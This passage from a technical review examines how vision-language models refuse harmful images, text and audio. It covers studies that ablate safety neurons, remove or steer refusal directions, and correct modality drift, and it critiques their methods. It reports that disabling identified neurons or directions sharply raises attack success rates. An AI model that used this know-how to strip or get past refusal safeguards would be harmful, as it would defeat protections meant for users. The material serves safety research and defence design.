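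| α | Layers 7–10: unsafe | Layers 7–10: safe | Layers 7–10: captioned | Layers 18–22: unsafe | Layers 18–22: safe | Layers 18–22: captioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 79 | 43 | 16 |
| 0.90 | 95 | 89 | 100 | 94 | 72 | 16 |
| 1.00 (unaltered) | 72 | 26 | 0 | 72 | 26 | 0 |
| 1.15 | 72 | 23 | 9 | 96 | 91 | 8 |
| 1.20 | 72 | 24 | 7 | 88 | 89 | 8 |

Reducing the output of layers 7 to 10 by 15% made the model refuse every unsafe image, but also every ordinary captioned image, none of which it had refused before. The model may have been unable to tell what the images showed, and it had not become better at detecting harm.

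Making the output at layers 18 to 22 either larger or smaller increased refusals of unsafe images. If the size of the output represented how dangerous an image looked, the two changes should have had opposite effects. A general disturbance to processing explains the result more easily.

Scaling the language model's layers seemed to raise or lower its overall refusal rate. Refusals of unsafe images fell to 37% at α = 0.85, and refusals of both safe and unsafe images rose to 98% at α = 1.2.

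Karamat and colleagues checked that accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, stayed at 44%. MMLU questions contain no images, so this check didn't test whether the model could still interpret a picture.

### Steering, and what it does to selectivity

For steering, Karamat and colleagues used the direction from the average safe hidden state to the average unsafe one, scaled to length 1. If this direction is e, they changed each token's hidden state h to

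h′ = h + α(h · e)e

The term (h · e)e is the part of h that lies along the direction e. The formula multiplies this part by 1 + α and leaves the rest unchanged. If h = (3, 4) and e = (1, 0), then α = 4 gives a new state of (15, 4). With α = −2, the new state is (−3, 4), so the part along e keeps its size but changes sign. A token that started at (−2, 4) would move to (−10, 4) with α = 4, which is further towards the "safe" end. A positive α therefore moves each token further in whichever direction it already leans along e, "safe" or "unsafe".

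Steering only the first few tokens had almost no effect. These are the refusal rates, in per cent, when Karamat and colleagues steered all visual tokens. Selectivity is the refusal rate for unsafe images minus the rate for safe ones, in percentage points.

| α | Layers 7–10: unsafe | Layers 7–10: safe | Layers 7–10: selectivity | Layers 18–20: unsafe | Layers 18–20: safe | Layers 18–20: selectivity |
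|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 96 | 88 | 8 | 84 | 20 | 64 |
| −2 | 82 | 30 | 52 | 82 | 26 | 56 |
| 0 (unaltered) | 84 | 32 | 52 | 84 | 32 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 24 | 60 | 82 | 28 | 54 |
| 1 | 94 | 60 | 34 | 82 | 32 | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | 44 | 26 | 84 | 38 | 46 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 80 | 66 | 14 |

Karamat and colleagues emphasise that steering layers 7 to 10 moved the refusal rate for unsafe images between 6% and 96%, which they call bidirectional refusal control. The steering was less impressive at separating unsafe images from safe ones. At α = 1, refusals rose by 10 percentage points for unsafe images but by 28 points for safe ones. At α = −4, the model refused nearly everything, and at α = 4 it refused almost nothing and no longer distinguished between the two groups.

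Refusals of unsafe images also changed irregularly as α rose from 0 to 4, first staying at 84%, then rising to 94%, falling to 70% and dropping to 6%. At α = −2, which reverses the supposed safety component, refusals hardly changed. This result isn't decisive, because four reversals in a row might partly cancel out, but one would not expect it from disabling a detector.

The unaltered model refused 84% of unsafe images and 32% of safe ones in the steering experiment, compared with 72% and 26% in the scaling experiment. The test images may have been different. All the steering rates are even numbers, which suggests 50 images in each group, while the scaling rates include odd numbers and so probably come from larger groups. Each result should be compared only with the baseline from its own experiment, because the 12-point gap between the baselines for unsafe images is three times the largest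 change in unsafe refusals from steering layers 18 to 20.

### Why steering the deeper layers did less

Karamat and colleagues conclude from layers 18 to 20 that a model can separate two classes of input without that separation controlling its behaviour. Their data support this for unsafe images, where refusals stayed between 80% and 84%. But refusals of safe images ranged from 20% to 66%, so steering these layers did affect the model's behaviour. Steering at α = −4 even gave the highest selectivity in the table, although the drop in safe refusals from 32% to 20% would be only six images out of 50.

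Another weakness of the comparison between depths is that the same α may not produce the same amount of change at each layer. If the part along e made up a tenth of the hidden state at layer 8 and a fiftieth at layer 19, α = 4 would disturb layer 8 much more. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* controls for this kind of problem by measuring each change relative to the hidden state receiving it and repeating the test with the sizes matched. Karamat and colleagues report no such control.

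The architecture may also protect the model from changes late in the encoder. Qwen3-VL-4B's encoder has 24 layers, and the language model receives the main features from the end of the encoder and additional features from the 6th, 12th and 18th layers. A disturbance at layers 7 to 10 therefore affects the main features and two of the three additional sets, while one at layers 18 to 20 leaves at least two of the additional sets unchanged.

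It's unclear how much those additional features would help. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* tested Qwen3-VL-4B with conflicting versions of a photograph, and the model's answers about an object's colour followed the main features and almost never the additional ones. In the 8B and 32B versions, however, the additional features gained influence when the main ones were degraded. If the same happens in the 4B version, they could partly make up for damage late in the encoder. These tests concerned colours and patterns, and the results might differ for a request that depends on recognising a whole scene.

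### A defence or a disturbance

The best evidence that the encoder has its own defence is that steering it at layers 7 to 10, along a direction based on safe and unsafe images, can nearly eliminate refusals. If the encoder marks images as harmful in these layers, steering could reduce refusals by disrupting that mark. But Karamat and colleagues don't report steering along random directions, so an equally large change unrelated to safety might have the same effect. They also don't report what question accompanied the images or whether the altered model could still describe them.

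The simpler explanation for both studies is that the altered image features disturbed the language model, even though the effects were opposite. Unfamiliar features made LLaVA-1.5 more likely to comply with harmful text, while weakened features made Qwen3-VL-4B refuse harmless pictures. A language model has no single correct response to features it can't interpret, so what it does will depend on its training and on how the features have changed.

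To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to alter the encoder and take the same measurements as in a test for double dissociation, and also count how many harmless images the model refuses. If the encoder had its own defence, disabling it would lower only the refusals of harmful images. Bachu and colleagues measured harmful replies to text and accuracy on visual questions. Karamat and colleagues used a different model and different alterations, and measured refusals of harmful and harmless images.

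## Whether text and images depend on the same safety neurons

A refusal has to form in the language model, whatever the image encoder contributes. Each layer of that model contains thousands of neurons, each holding a single number, so researchers can look for separate safety mechanisms among neurons rather than whole layers.

Two 2026 studies report results that at first seem to conflict. *SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, July 2026) describes a compact set of safety neurons that text, images and audio share. The safety-neuron study (Li and colleagues, August 2026) found dozens of safety neurons for text in every model and almost none for images.

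### A search for neurons that cause refusal

Li and colleagues ran much the same search twice in each of their ten VLMs. For text they used 900 harmful requests and 900 harmless instructions. For images they used 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures, all with the neutral question from VISAFE-EVAL. A model has about a million candidate neurons, too many to test one at a time, so they narrowed them down in four steps:

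1. They recorded activations at the last token and trained probes to tell harmful requests that the model had refused from harmless ones that it had answered. This left 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model, and they took at most 500 of the highest-ranked to the next step.
2. They replaced each candidate's activation with its average over safe requests, as if the input had looked safe to that neuron alone. They then measured how much less likely the reply was to open with a stock refusal such as "I cannot", averaged over 250 harmful requests.
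3. They did the same with 300 control neurons from outside the pool, and kept a candidate only if its effect clearly exceeded theirs.
4. They disabled everything they had found and repeated the search, for three rounds in all.

The comparison in the third step is

Z = (average drop for the candidate − average drop for the controls) / standard deviation of the controls

If replacing one neuron makes a refusal opening 2 percentage points less likely, while the controls average a 0.1-point drop with a standard deviation of 0.4, then Z is 4.75, far outside the range of the controls. Li and colleagues also corrected for the number of candidates, because some of 500 neurons would look important by chance.

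The repeated rounds are meant to catch self-repair by backup neurons. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the total. Three rounds may not be enough. In Gemma-4-31B, the third round found 30 neurons, one more than the second, so a fourth would probably have found more.

The probe results are weaker evidence about refusal than they appear. Li and colleagues labelled requests by whether the model refused them, but discarded harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. All the remaining refused requests were harmful and all the answered ones were harmless, so a probe could succeed by recognising harmful subjects such as weapons. The evidence that a neuron affects refusal comes from the replacement test.

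### What happens when the neurons are disabled

Each model had 48 to 130 confirmed text neurons (88 on average) and 0 to 9 confirmed visual neurons (4 on average). The text neurons were mostly in the middle layers, in the part of the feed-forward network that controls how much of each signal passes through. The visual neurons had no consistent location, although the search for them covered one more type of component.

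Li and colleagues then disabled each set and tested the models on VISAFE-EVAL. In the table, "harmful text" means the typed request, averaged over all eight image conditions. "Image-only harm" means a harmful image with the neutral question. The figures are refusal rates in per cent, with the rates after ablation calculated from the reported changes.

| Model | Text / visual neurons | Harmful text: before → text neurons disabled | Image-only harm: before → text neurons disabled | Image-only harm: visual neurons disabled |
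|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 / 1 | 84.8 → 12.8 | 62.1 → 37.6 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 / 4 | 93.0 → 6.0 | 56.3 → 30.0 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 / 3 | 98.3 → 87.2 | 89.2 → 74.7 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 / 1 | 97.0 → 70.0 | 88.7 → 63.1 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 / 9 | 98.3 → 90.3 | 93.4 → 60.7 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 / 8 | 97.9 → 57.9 | 50.8 → 41.6 | 56.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 / 5 | 88.3 → 45.2 | 57.8 → 44.2 | 55.7 |
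| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 / 9 | 89.3 → 40.4 | 55.4 → 31.1 | 48.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 / 0 | 98.4 → 71.7 | 89.1 → 62.7 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 / 0 | 72.5 → 7.5 | 10.4 → 10.6 | – |

Disabling the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful text by 43 points on average, and disabling the visual neurons changed it by about 1 point. For image-only harm, disabling the text neurons lowered refusal by 20 points on average. Disabling the visual neurons raised it by 5 points on average, but the changes ranged from a drop of 7 to a rise of 24.

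Li and colleagues identified the text neurons in Qwen3.5-9B using typed requests with no images. Disabling these neurons lowered refusal by 33 points when the harm was only in the image, but by only 8 points for harmful text. This suggests that they are not part of a mechanism for text alone.

The drop for text in that model may be small because its text neurons mainly affect how it words a refusal, not whether it refuses. The search tends to select such neurons because it measures the probability of a stock opening. Li and colleagues checked this by counting lost stock phrases and lost refusals separately on text-only requests. In Qwen3.5-9B, for every 100 replies that lost their stock phrases, only about 9 stopped being refusals. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B the figure was about 85, so its text neurons do affect whether it refuses.

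### Two Qwen models and the double dissociation

Disabling the text neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B reduced refusals from 84.8% to 12.8% for harmful text and from 62.1% to 37.6% for image-only harm. Disabling the one visual neuron slightly increased both refusal rates. This suggests that the text neurons contribute to refusals of both kinds of input. The results don't show the double dissociation expected from two separate mechanisms, where disabling the text neurons would reduce only refusals of harmful text and disabling the visual neuron would reduce only refusals of harmful images.

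They can't account for all of them, though. Before the ablation, the model refused harmful text more often than image-only harm. Afterwards, it refused image-only harm about three times as often as harmful text. A single mechanism with one danger signal and one threshold can't easily produce that reversal. Qwen3-VL-2B shows the same reversal, refusing 6% of harmful text and 30% of image-only harm after the ablation.

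Something other than the text neurons must produce the remaining image refusals. It could be a visual safety mechanism that the search missed, perhaps in components larger than single neurons. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, reports that disabling 32 attention heads weakened safety. The cause could also have little to do with safety, since the judge counts vague non-answers as refusals.

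The effect on text varies widely between tests. On typed requests without images, disabling the same 105 neurons lowered refusal by only 21 points for held-out requests similar to those used to find the neurons, and by 16.5 points for requests from another benchmark. The 72-point drop was on VISAFE-EVAL, where seven of the eight conditions include an image. The neurons may matter more when an image is present, or refusing VISAFE-EVAL's requests may depend on them more.

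This final test also doesn't compare the effect of disabling all 105 neurons with that of disabling 105 random ones, although Li and colleagues used control neurons to select each candidate. Disabling the 105 seems unlikely to have caused general damage, since MMLU scores changed by at most 0.3 points in seven models.

Their check on visual ability is less reassuring. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 19.6% before any ablation. That is about what guessing would score, so the test could hardly have shown damage from ablation. The low scores may come from how they ran the test, because they report 30.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, while Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured 50.9% for the same model in *One Anchor for All*.

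Disabling the 92 text neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered refusal rates by 11.1 points for harmful text and 14.5 points for image-only harm. The similar drops again suggest that the neurons serve both kinds of input. The model still refused 87% of harmful text inputs and 75% of inputs with image-only harm, so although Li and colleagues call the text neurons the dominant refusal pathway, in this model they are dominant only in comparison with the visual neurons.

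### What the image search could miss

Several visual neurons had large effects on pictures like those in the search, though they appear unimportant on VISAFE-EVAL. Disabling the single visual neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusal by 40 points on held-out pictures from the search collection, but raised it by 7 points on VISAFE-EVAL's harmful images with the same neutral question. The difference must come from the pictures, and BeaverTails-V supplied 82.5% of the harmful ones in the search.

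Li and colleagues conclude that these neurons respond to surface features of that collection. They may well be right, but a narrow detector, such as one for blood or guns, would give similar results. For those pictures, the neuron affected refusals of harmful images without lowering refusals of harmful text, which is half of a double dissociation. The other half is missing, because disabling the text neurons also lowers refusals of image-only harm. These results would fit a network in which a few visual detectors feed into a mechanism that text also uses.

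Gemma-4-31B refused over 90% of the harmful pictures in the search, yet no visual neuron passed the test. Disabling its 123 text neurons lowered refusal of image-only harm by 26 points on VISAFE-EVAL, so at least some of them contribute to refusing harmful images. The search with images should in principle have found those neurons again, so its failure to find any shows how much it can miss.

Finding 123 neurons in Gemma with text and none with images doesn't mean that the two kinds of input use different neurons. The neurons involved in refusing images may each contribute too little to stand out from the controls, or the image probes may have ranked them too low to reach the replacement test. Gemma might also begin its replies to pictures with a description and refuse in the second sentence, which a measure based on the first word would miss. The search also found no visual neurons in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking,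 but that model refused fewer than 6% of the pictures, so there was little behaviour to explain.

### Five directions for text and fifty for images

Li and colleagues also argue that text safety occupies about five directions in hidden-state space, while visual safety needs at least 50. They calculated which directions best separate harmful from harmless inputs, v₁, v₂ and so on, and removed the first k of them from the hidden states at one layer:

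h′ = h − (h · v₁)v₁ − … − (h · v_k)v_k

If h = (3, 4, 5) and the first two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), removing both leaves (0, 0, 5). The researchers then counted replies with stock refusal phrases and repeated the test with random directions. The table gives the change in refusals for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points. The last column subtracts the effect of random directions on images.

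| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Images | Images, random directions | Images, beyond random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

The effect on text levels off after five directions, but it is small. Removing 100 directions lowers refusal by only 7 points, so nearly everything that makes the model refuse harmful text must either lie outside those directions or recover in later layers. If five directions held most of text safety, removing them should have stopped most refusals, as Arditi and colleagues did in text-only models by removing a single direction from every layer.

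For images, the raw effect grows from 33 points at five directions to 53 at 50, and the claim about 50 directions is based on this growth. However, random directions also become more damaging as more are used. Li and colleagues note that the effect beyond that of random directions grows from 22 points at five directions to 28 at 50. It was already 25 points with one direction. By this measure, the visual effect is not diffuse, because almost all of it comes from the first direction.

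The other models support the claim somewhat better. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the effect on images grew from 7 points with five directions to 42 with 50, and in the 8B version it grew from 4 to 19. But Li and colleagues tested random directions only in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where 50 random directions alone caused a 25-point drop. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking is the only model with a large effect on text that levels off, at 48 points with five directions and 52 with 50, but it refuses too few harmful images to compare the effects on text and images.

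### Neurons that text, images and audio share

Yu and colleagues studied models that accept audio as well as text and images, and used a much simpler method to select neurons. They scored each neuron in the feed-forward networks by multiplying its average activation by the vector it adds to the hidden state, then taking the length of the result. A neuron with an average activation of 0.5 and a vector of length 4 would score 2.

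For each input type (text, images and audio), the researchers selected the top 3% of neurons in every layer on 472 harmful requests, then removed any that were also in the top 3% on 1,000 ordinary requests. The shared neurons are those that remained for all three input types. The next table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, before and after the researchers disabled each set of neurons.

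| Neurons disabled | Tested on | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | VITA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text list | Text | 1.8 → 28.8 | 10.0 → 58.4 |
| Audio list | Text with audio | 23.2 → 49.0 | 22.0 → 52.6 |
| Image list | Text with images | 29.7 → 59.1 | 33.7 → 51.4 |
| Shared neurons | Text with images | 29.7 → 52.1 | 33.7 → 50.5 |
| Shared neurons | Average over input combinations | 29.1 → 45.2 | 27.7 → 46.5 |

Disabling the same number of random neurons never changed the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 4 points. Scores on OmniBench, which tests understanding of images and audio, hardly changed when the shared neurons were disabled. On requests with images, disabling only the shared neurons raised the ASR by 22 points in Qwen2.5-Omni and 17 in VITA, compared with 29 and 18 for disabling the whole image list. Most of the image list's effect on the ASR therefore comes from neurons that are also on the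 text and audio lists.

When Yu and colleagues strengthened the shared neurons by tripling their activations, without any training, the attack success rate for text with images fell from 51.2% to 12.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 46.0% to 17.0% in VITA on another benchmark. Refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming rose by at most 3 percentage points.

Fine-tuning only these neurons worked even better. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it lowered the average ASR from 29.1% to 4.6%, compared with 21.0% after fine-tuning an equal number of random neurons. Both methods also reduced the ASR for harmful requests with video, although the researchers had used no video to find or train the neurons.

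The overlap is harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues added a written warning to every harmful request, stating that it was unsafe and that the model should refuse it, and left ordinary requests unchanged. They explain that jailbreaks suppress the safety response, so the warning was needed to bring it out. But a neuron that responds to the warning could appear on all three lists even if harmful images and harmful audio had their own detectors. The ablations show that the shared neurons matter for refusal, but not whether they detect harm or only trigger the refusal after other neurons detect it.

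Yu and colleagues also tested each list only on its own type of input. A test for double dissociation would disable the neurons found only on the image list, then those found only on the text list, and measure refusal on both types of input each time.

The closest thing to a replication is *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026), by Shi, Shen and colleagues, a team with several of the same members. They applied almost the same neuron-selection rule to Qwen3-VL-8B in ten languages. Within a language, 70% to 80% of the neurons they selected for harmful images and harmful text were the same. Disabling the selected neurons raised the attack success rate from 30.7% to 51.2% when the harm was mainly in the image, and from 19.6% to 58.4% when it was mainly in the text.

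Some of that overlap may come from the method. Both kinds of harmful request came from one benchmark, and the researchers excluded neurons using ordinary questions from another, so a neuron that responds to any difference between the benchmarks could end up on both the text and image lists. The fine-tuning results are also poor evidence on whether the neurons are shared. Training random neurons lowered the attack success rate to 7.7% for images and 7.3% for text, nearly as low as the 6.2% and 5.5% from training the selected neurons.

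*One Anchor for All*, from largely the same team, suggests that being on both lists is not enough to make a neuron important. Disabling neurons shared across languages as well as input types raised the ASR in Qwen3-VL-8B to about 50% for both kinds of harm. Disabling the remaining neurons shared by text and images raised it only to 34.8% for images and 26.4% for text.

### Two definitions of a safety neuron

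Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues mostly measure different things. Li and colleagues count a neuron as a safety neuron only if it has a detectable effect on refusal by itself. Yu and colleagues look for neurons that are unusually active on harmful requests, and test their effect only as a group. These groups can also be far larger. In a model with 36 layers and 12,000 feed-forward neurons per layer, the top 3% would be about 13,000 neurons before any subtraction, compared with the 88 text neurons that Li and colleagues found on average.

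One method can miss a neuron because its individual effect is too small, while the other can easily select it. If refusing a harmful image depends on thousands of small contributions, Li and colleagues would find almost no visual neurons, and Yu and colleagues would still see attacks succeed more often when they disabled the whole group. Li and colleagues write that "diffuse" doesn't mean absent. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B fit this explanation. Disabling Li and colleagues' 92 neurons had a modest effect, while disabling the larger set in the ten-language study raised the ASR by 21 points for images and 39 for text, though the two studies used different benchmarks and judges.

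The two groups disagree about how to make models refuse harmful images more reliably. Li and colleagues expect this to require training signals aimed directly at visual representations, because the text mechanism won't extend to images by itself. In Qwen2.5-Omni and VITA, however, Yu and colleagues made image attacks much less successful just by amplifying neurons that text and audio also use. This doesn't refute the prediction, because the two groups studied different models.

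## Whether all input types share one refusal direction

A direction in hidden-state space can combine small contributions from thousands of neurons, so text and images could share a refusal direction even if few single neurons have a measurable effect on both. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction for typed requests. Several groups have since tested it on images, audio and video, and it apparently works for them too, at least in the late layers.

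### A refusal direction and a drift direction

In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo and colleagues studied three open-weight models that accept text, images and audio: Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B. They gave each model 520 harmful typed requests and sorted these by whether the model refused. If h is the last token's hidden state at some layer, the refusal direction at that layer is

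r = average h of refused requests − average h of answered requests

Both groups consist of harmful requests, so r mainly reflects whether the model refuses, not how dangerous the request is. The paper doesn't give the size of the answered group. Chat models usually refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, so that group's average may come from few examples.

To measure modality drift, the shift in hidden states when the same content arrives in another form, they used a benchmark called Omni-SafetyBench. It contains 972 harmful requests, each in 24 formats that use text, images, audio and video alone or together. For 472 of the requests, they compared the text version with the others:

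g₀ = average (h of the other version − h of the text version)

Some of this drift may run along r. They subtracted that part, which leaves a direction perpendicular to r:

g = g₀ − [(g₀ · r) / (r · r)] r

This example uses invented numbers and a hidden state with two entries instead of thousands. Refused text requests average (6, 1) and answered ones average (2, 1), so r = (4, 0). One request has the hidden state (5, 1) as text and (3, 7) as an image, so its drift is (−2, 6). The fraction in the formula is −8/16, or −0.5, so the part of the drift along r is (−2, 0) and g = (0, 6). Presenting the request as an image therefore moves it 2 units towards compliance and 6 units at right angles to r.

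Subtracting half of g from the image's hidden state gives (3, 4). The first entry is still 3, so this correction doesn't push the model towards refusal at that layer. If the model then refuses, later layers must have responded differently to the changed state.

### Similar directions, measured late

Guo and colleagues also estimated a separate refusal direction for each format, using that format's refused and answered requests, and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair. Identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1, while random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have one close to 0. In all three models, the directions for different formats were highly similar, especially at the final layer.

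This is evidence against fully separate mechanisms, but Guo and colleagues measured close to the output, where even separate detectors would give matching directions. They used the last 12 of 36 layers in the two smaller models and the last 16 in Qwen3-Omni, because the directions were unstable in earlier layers. A direction that separates "yes" answers from "no" answers would probably match across formats in these late layers too, though it has nothing to do with safety.

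Two directions can also have a high cosine but differ greatly in length, because cosine measures only the angle between them. In the invented example, suppose refused images average (4, 7) and answered images average (3, 7). The direction for images is then (1, 0), which has a cosine of exactly 1 with r. But the gap between refused and answered requests is 1 unit for images and 4 for text, so a small disturbance could move a harmful image to the answered side.

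### A shrinking gap

Guo and colleagues measure the size of this gap with conditional refusal separability (CRS). They take harmful requests with a similar amount of drift, note each one's position along r, and calculate how well the refused and answered ones separate. The score for a single request is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from requests with the same outcome and b its average distance from requests with the other outcome. CRS is the average of s. If a refused request is 2 units from the other refused ones and 8 from the answered ones, s is 0.75. If the answered ones are only 2.5 units away, s is 0.2.

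In all three models, CRS fell and ASR rose as drift increased. Guo and colleagues call this safety geometry collapse. In their plot for MiniCPM-o-4.5, image-only requests had drifted furthest.

The correlation doesn't show that drift causes compliance. Each format has its own range of drift, so requests with different amounts of drift are mostly in different formats, and formats also differ in other ways, such as how clearly they convey the request. Within a format, refused and answered requests had drifted by about the same amount. If drift determined the outcome, we would expect answered images to have drifted further than refused ones.

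The direction can still affect behaviour when CRS is low. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, answers and abstentions overlapped most in Phi-3-Vision, less in LLaVA-v1.6 and least in Qwen3-VL, but subtracting the direction that points from answering to abstaining reduced abstentions in all three.

On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about what a picture contains, abstentions in Phi-3-Vision fell from 36% to 10% and correct answers rose from 55% to 85%. In Qwen3-VL, abstentions fell from 56% to 1%, but correct answers rose by only 27 points while wrong ones rose by 30. Guessing would produce about the same split, so some of those abstentions were probably sensible. Every question in this study came with an image and none was harmful, so the study doesn't test whether text and images share a refusal direction.

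### Correcting the drift

To test g's causal effect, Guo and colleagues subtracted a multiple of it from the hidden states at every layer while the model processed the input. The attack success rate generally fell as the multiple grew. Small multiples sometimes improved performance on ordinary tasks, but large ones damaged it. Because g is perpendicular to r, the researchers conclude that the later layers restored refusal on their own, which they call self-rectification.

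Another possible explanation is that subtracting g adds a general signal of harm to any input. The paper estimates drift only from harmful requests, so if the text version of a harmful request carries a stronger signal of harm than the image version, g will contain some of that difference. Making g perpendicular to r doesn't prevent this, since r comes from comparing harmful requests with each other and may miss much of what distinguishes them from harmless ones. Estimating drift from harmless content would avoid the problem. A comparison with random directions of the same length would also help, but the paper doesn't include one.

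Their defence, ReGap, adjusts the correction to the input:

1. The model processes the input up to a chosen layer twice, once as normal and once with a small correction in the earlier layers.
2. ReGap measures how far the small correction moved the hidden state along r.
3. If the movement exceeds a threshold, ReGap applies a strong correction at every layer. Otherwise it applies a weak one.
4. The model writes its reply without further intervention.

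Harmful inputs moved further along r than harmless ones, and the threshold separated them with 92% to 100% accuracy. The two groups came from different collections, which may account for some of the separation.

The table gives ASR in per cent, before and after. The first four columns of results are from Omni-SafetyBench.

| Model | Images | Audio | Video | All formats | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
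| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1 → 17.1 | 56.6 → 8.9 | 65.6 → 34.0 | 65.7 → 20.8 | 76.8 → 14.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4 → 30.6 | 57.6 → 14.2 | 72.6 → 63.0 | 64.1 → 27.8 | 69.8 → 65.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.8 → 48.5 | 20.8 → 8.8 | 74.4 → 12.0 | 54.5 → 27.5 | 58.1 → 36.3 |

Scores on OmniBench rose slightly in all three models. The improvement in safety is therefore unlikely to come from general damage.

In MiniCPM-o-4.5, however, ReGap cut ASR by 56 points for the images in Omni-SafetyBench but by only 4 points on MM-SafetyBench. The drift direction and threshold came from Omni-SafetyBench requests that were not in the test, and they seem to transfer badly in this model. Part of the difference may also come from the scoring. On Omni-SafetyBench, the judge first discards replies that show no understanding of the request, whereas on MM-SafetyBench every reply that isn't a refusal counts as a successful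 attack.

Some of the published settings are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. All nine thresholds are below zero, so ReGap can treat an input as recovering strongly even if the small correction moved it away from refusal. For audio with text in MiniCPM-o-4.5, the strong correction is listed as 0 and the weak one as −0.1. About 99% of harmful requests in this format passed the threshold, so nearly all of them should have received no correction. Yet their ASR fell from 35.2% to 16.6%. Either the setting is a misprint or something else lowered the rate.

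### Using a text direction on images, audio and video

Guo and colleagues also tried simply adding r itself to the last token's hidden state. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this reduced ASR from 82.1% to 3.5% for images, from 56.6% to 1.6% for audio and from 65.6% to 7.6% for video. A direction calculated from typed requests alone can evidently trigger refusals for all three input types.

Adding r triggered refusals almost indiscriminately. Accuracy on OmniBench fell from 32.4% to 15.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model must often have given no usable answer. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, adding r even raised the attack success rate for audio with text, from 35.2% to 50.6%.

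D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, looked for a more selective way to use a text direction. They calculated this direction from harmful typed requests that the model refused and ordinary typed instructions that it followed. They then enlarged the existing component of an image's hidden state along that direction, using the formula that Karamat and colleagues applied to the image encoder. This should make the model refuse only harmful images, if those lie on the "refuse" side and harmless ones on the "accept" side.

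Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and InternVL3.5-8B were asked to caption safe and unsafe images while one layer at a time was steered. At most layers, the models refused more unsafe images than safe ones. This is better evidence of a shared direction than the effect of adding r, because it means that the safe and unsafe images differed along a direction calculated without any images. However, steering caused severe over-refusal at some layers. At layer 10, Gemma-3 refused 96.4% of the safe images.

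The cause was an offset in Gemma-3's hidden states. Safe and unsafe images both lay far towards the "refuse" end of the text direction, so enlarging that component pushed both towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues removed the offset by centring. They averaged the model's hidden states for plain, randomly coloured images and subtracted this average from the hidden state of each new image.

Suppose a safe image scores 9 along the text direction, an unsafe one scores 11, and the coloured images average 10 (again, invented numbers). Doubling the scores gives 18 and 22, which moves both images much nearer to refusal. Centring the scores by subtracting that average gives −1 and 1, which makes it easy to push only the unsafe image towards refusal.

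Their full method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), does this at a layer chosen using only text and coloured images. It caps each push at the distance between the current hidden state and the nearer of two averages, one for accepted text and one for refused text. D'Incà and colleagues report a 59.4% gain (apparently in percentage points) in Qwen3-VL's refusals on a video jailbreak benchmark, although they used no harmful videos to set up the method.

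Gemma-3 doesn't normally refuse harmless photographs, even though their hidden states are offset towards the end of the direction where it refuses text. So although text and images seem to share the direction, refusal seems to begin at a different point along it for each.

### Does the image hide the harm or block the refusal?

Researchers disagree about what drift does to a harmful request. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general account, in which an image moves the hidden state outside the region where the language model learned to be safe. The image's content mattered little, since LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 61.5% of harmful typed questions paired with an unrelated photograph and 56.9% of those paired with a blank image, compared with 1.9% of the questions alone.

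The correction method CMRM estimates the shift that a meaningless image causes and reverses it, which lowered the rate of unsafe responses with photographs from 61.5% to 3.2%. Images may weaken safety in this way only in older models such as LLaVA-1.5, because blank images hardly changed the average attack success rate of the 16 models in MMJailBench.

Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, proposed that the image makes the model treat a harmful request as safer. Their method, ShiftDC, compares the request with a text version of it and removes the part of the shift between them that runs from harmful towards harmless. As Guo and colleagues implement it, ShiftDC would move the image in the invented example from (3, 7) to (5, 7). This corrects the 2-unit shift towards compliance but leaves the 6-unit sideways shift, whereas ReGap does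 the reverse.

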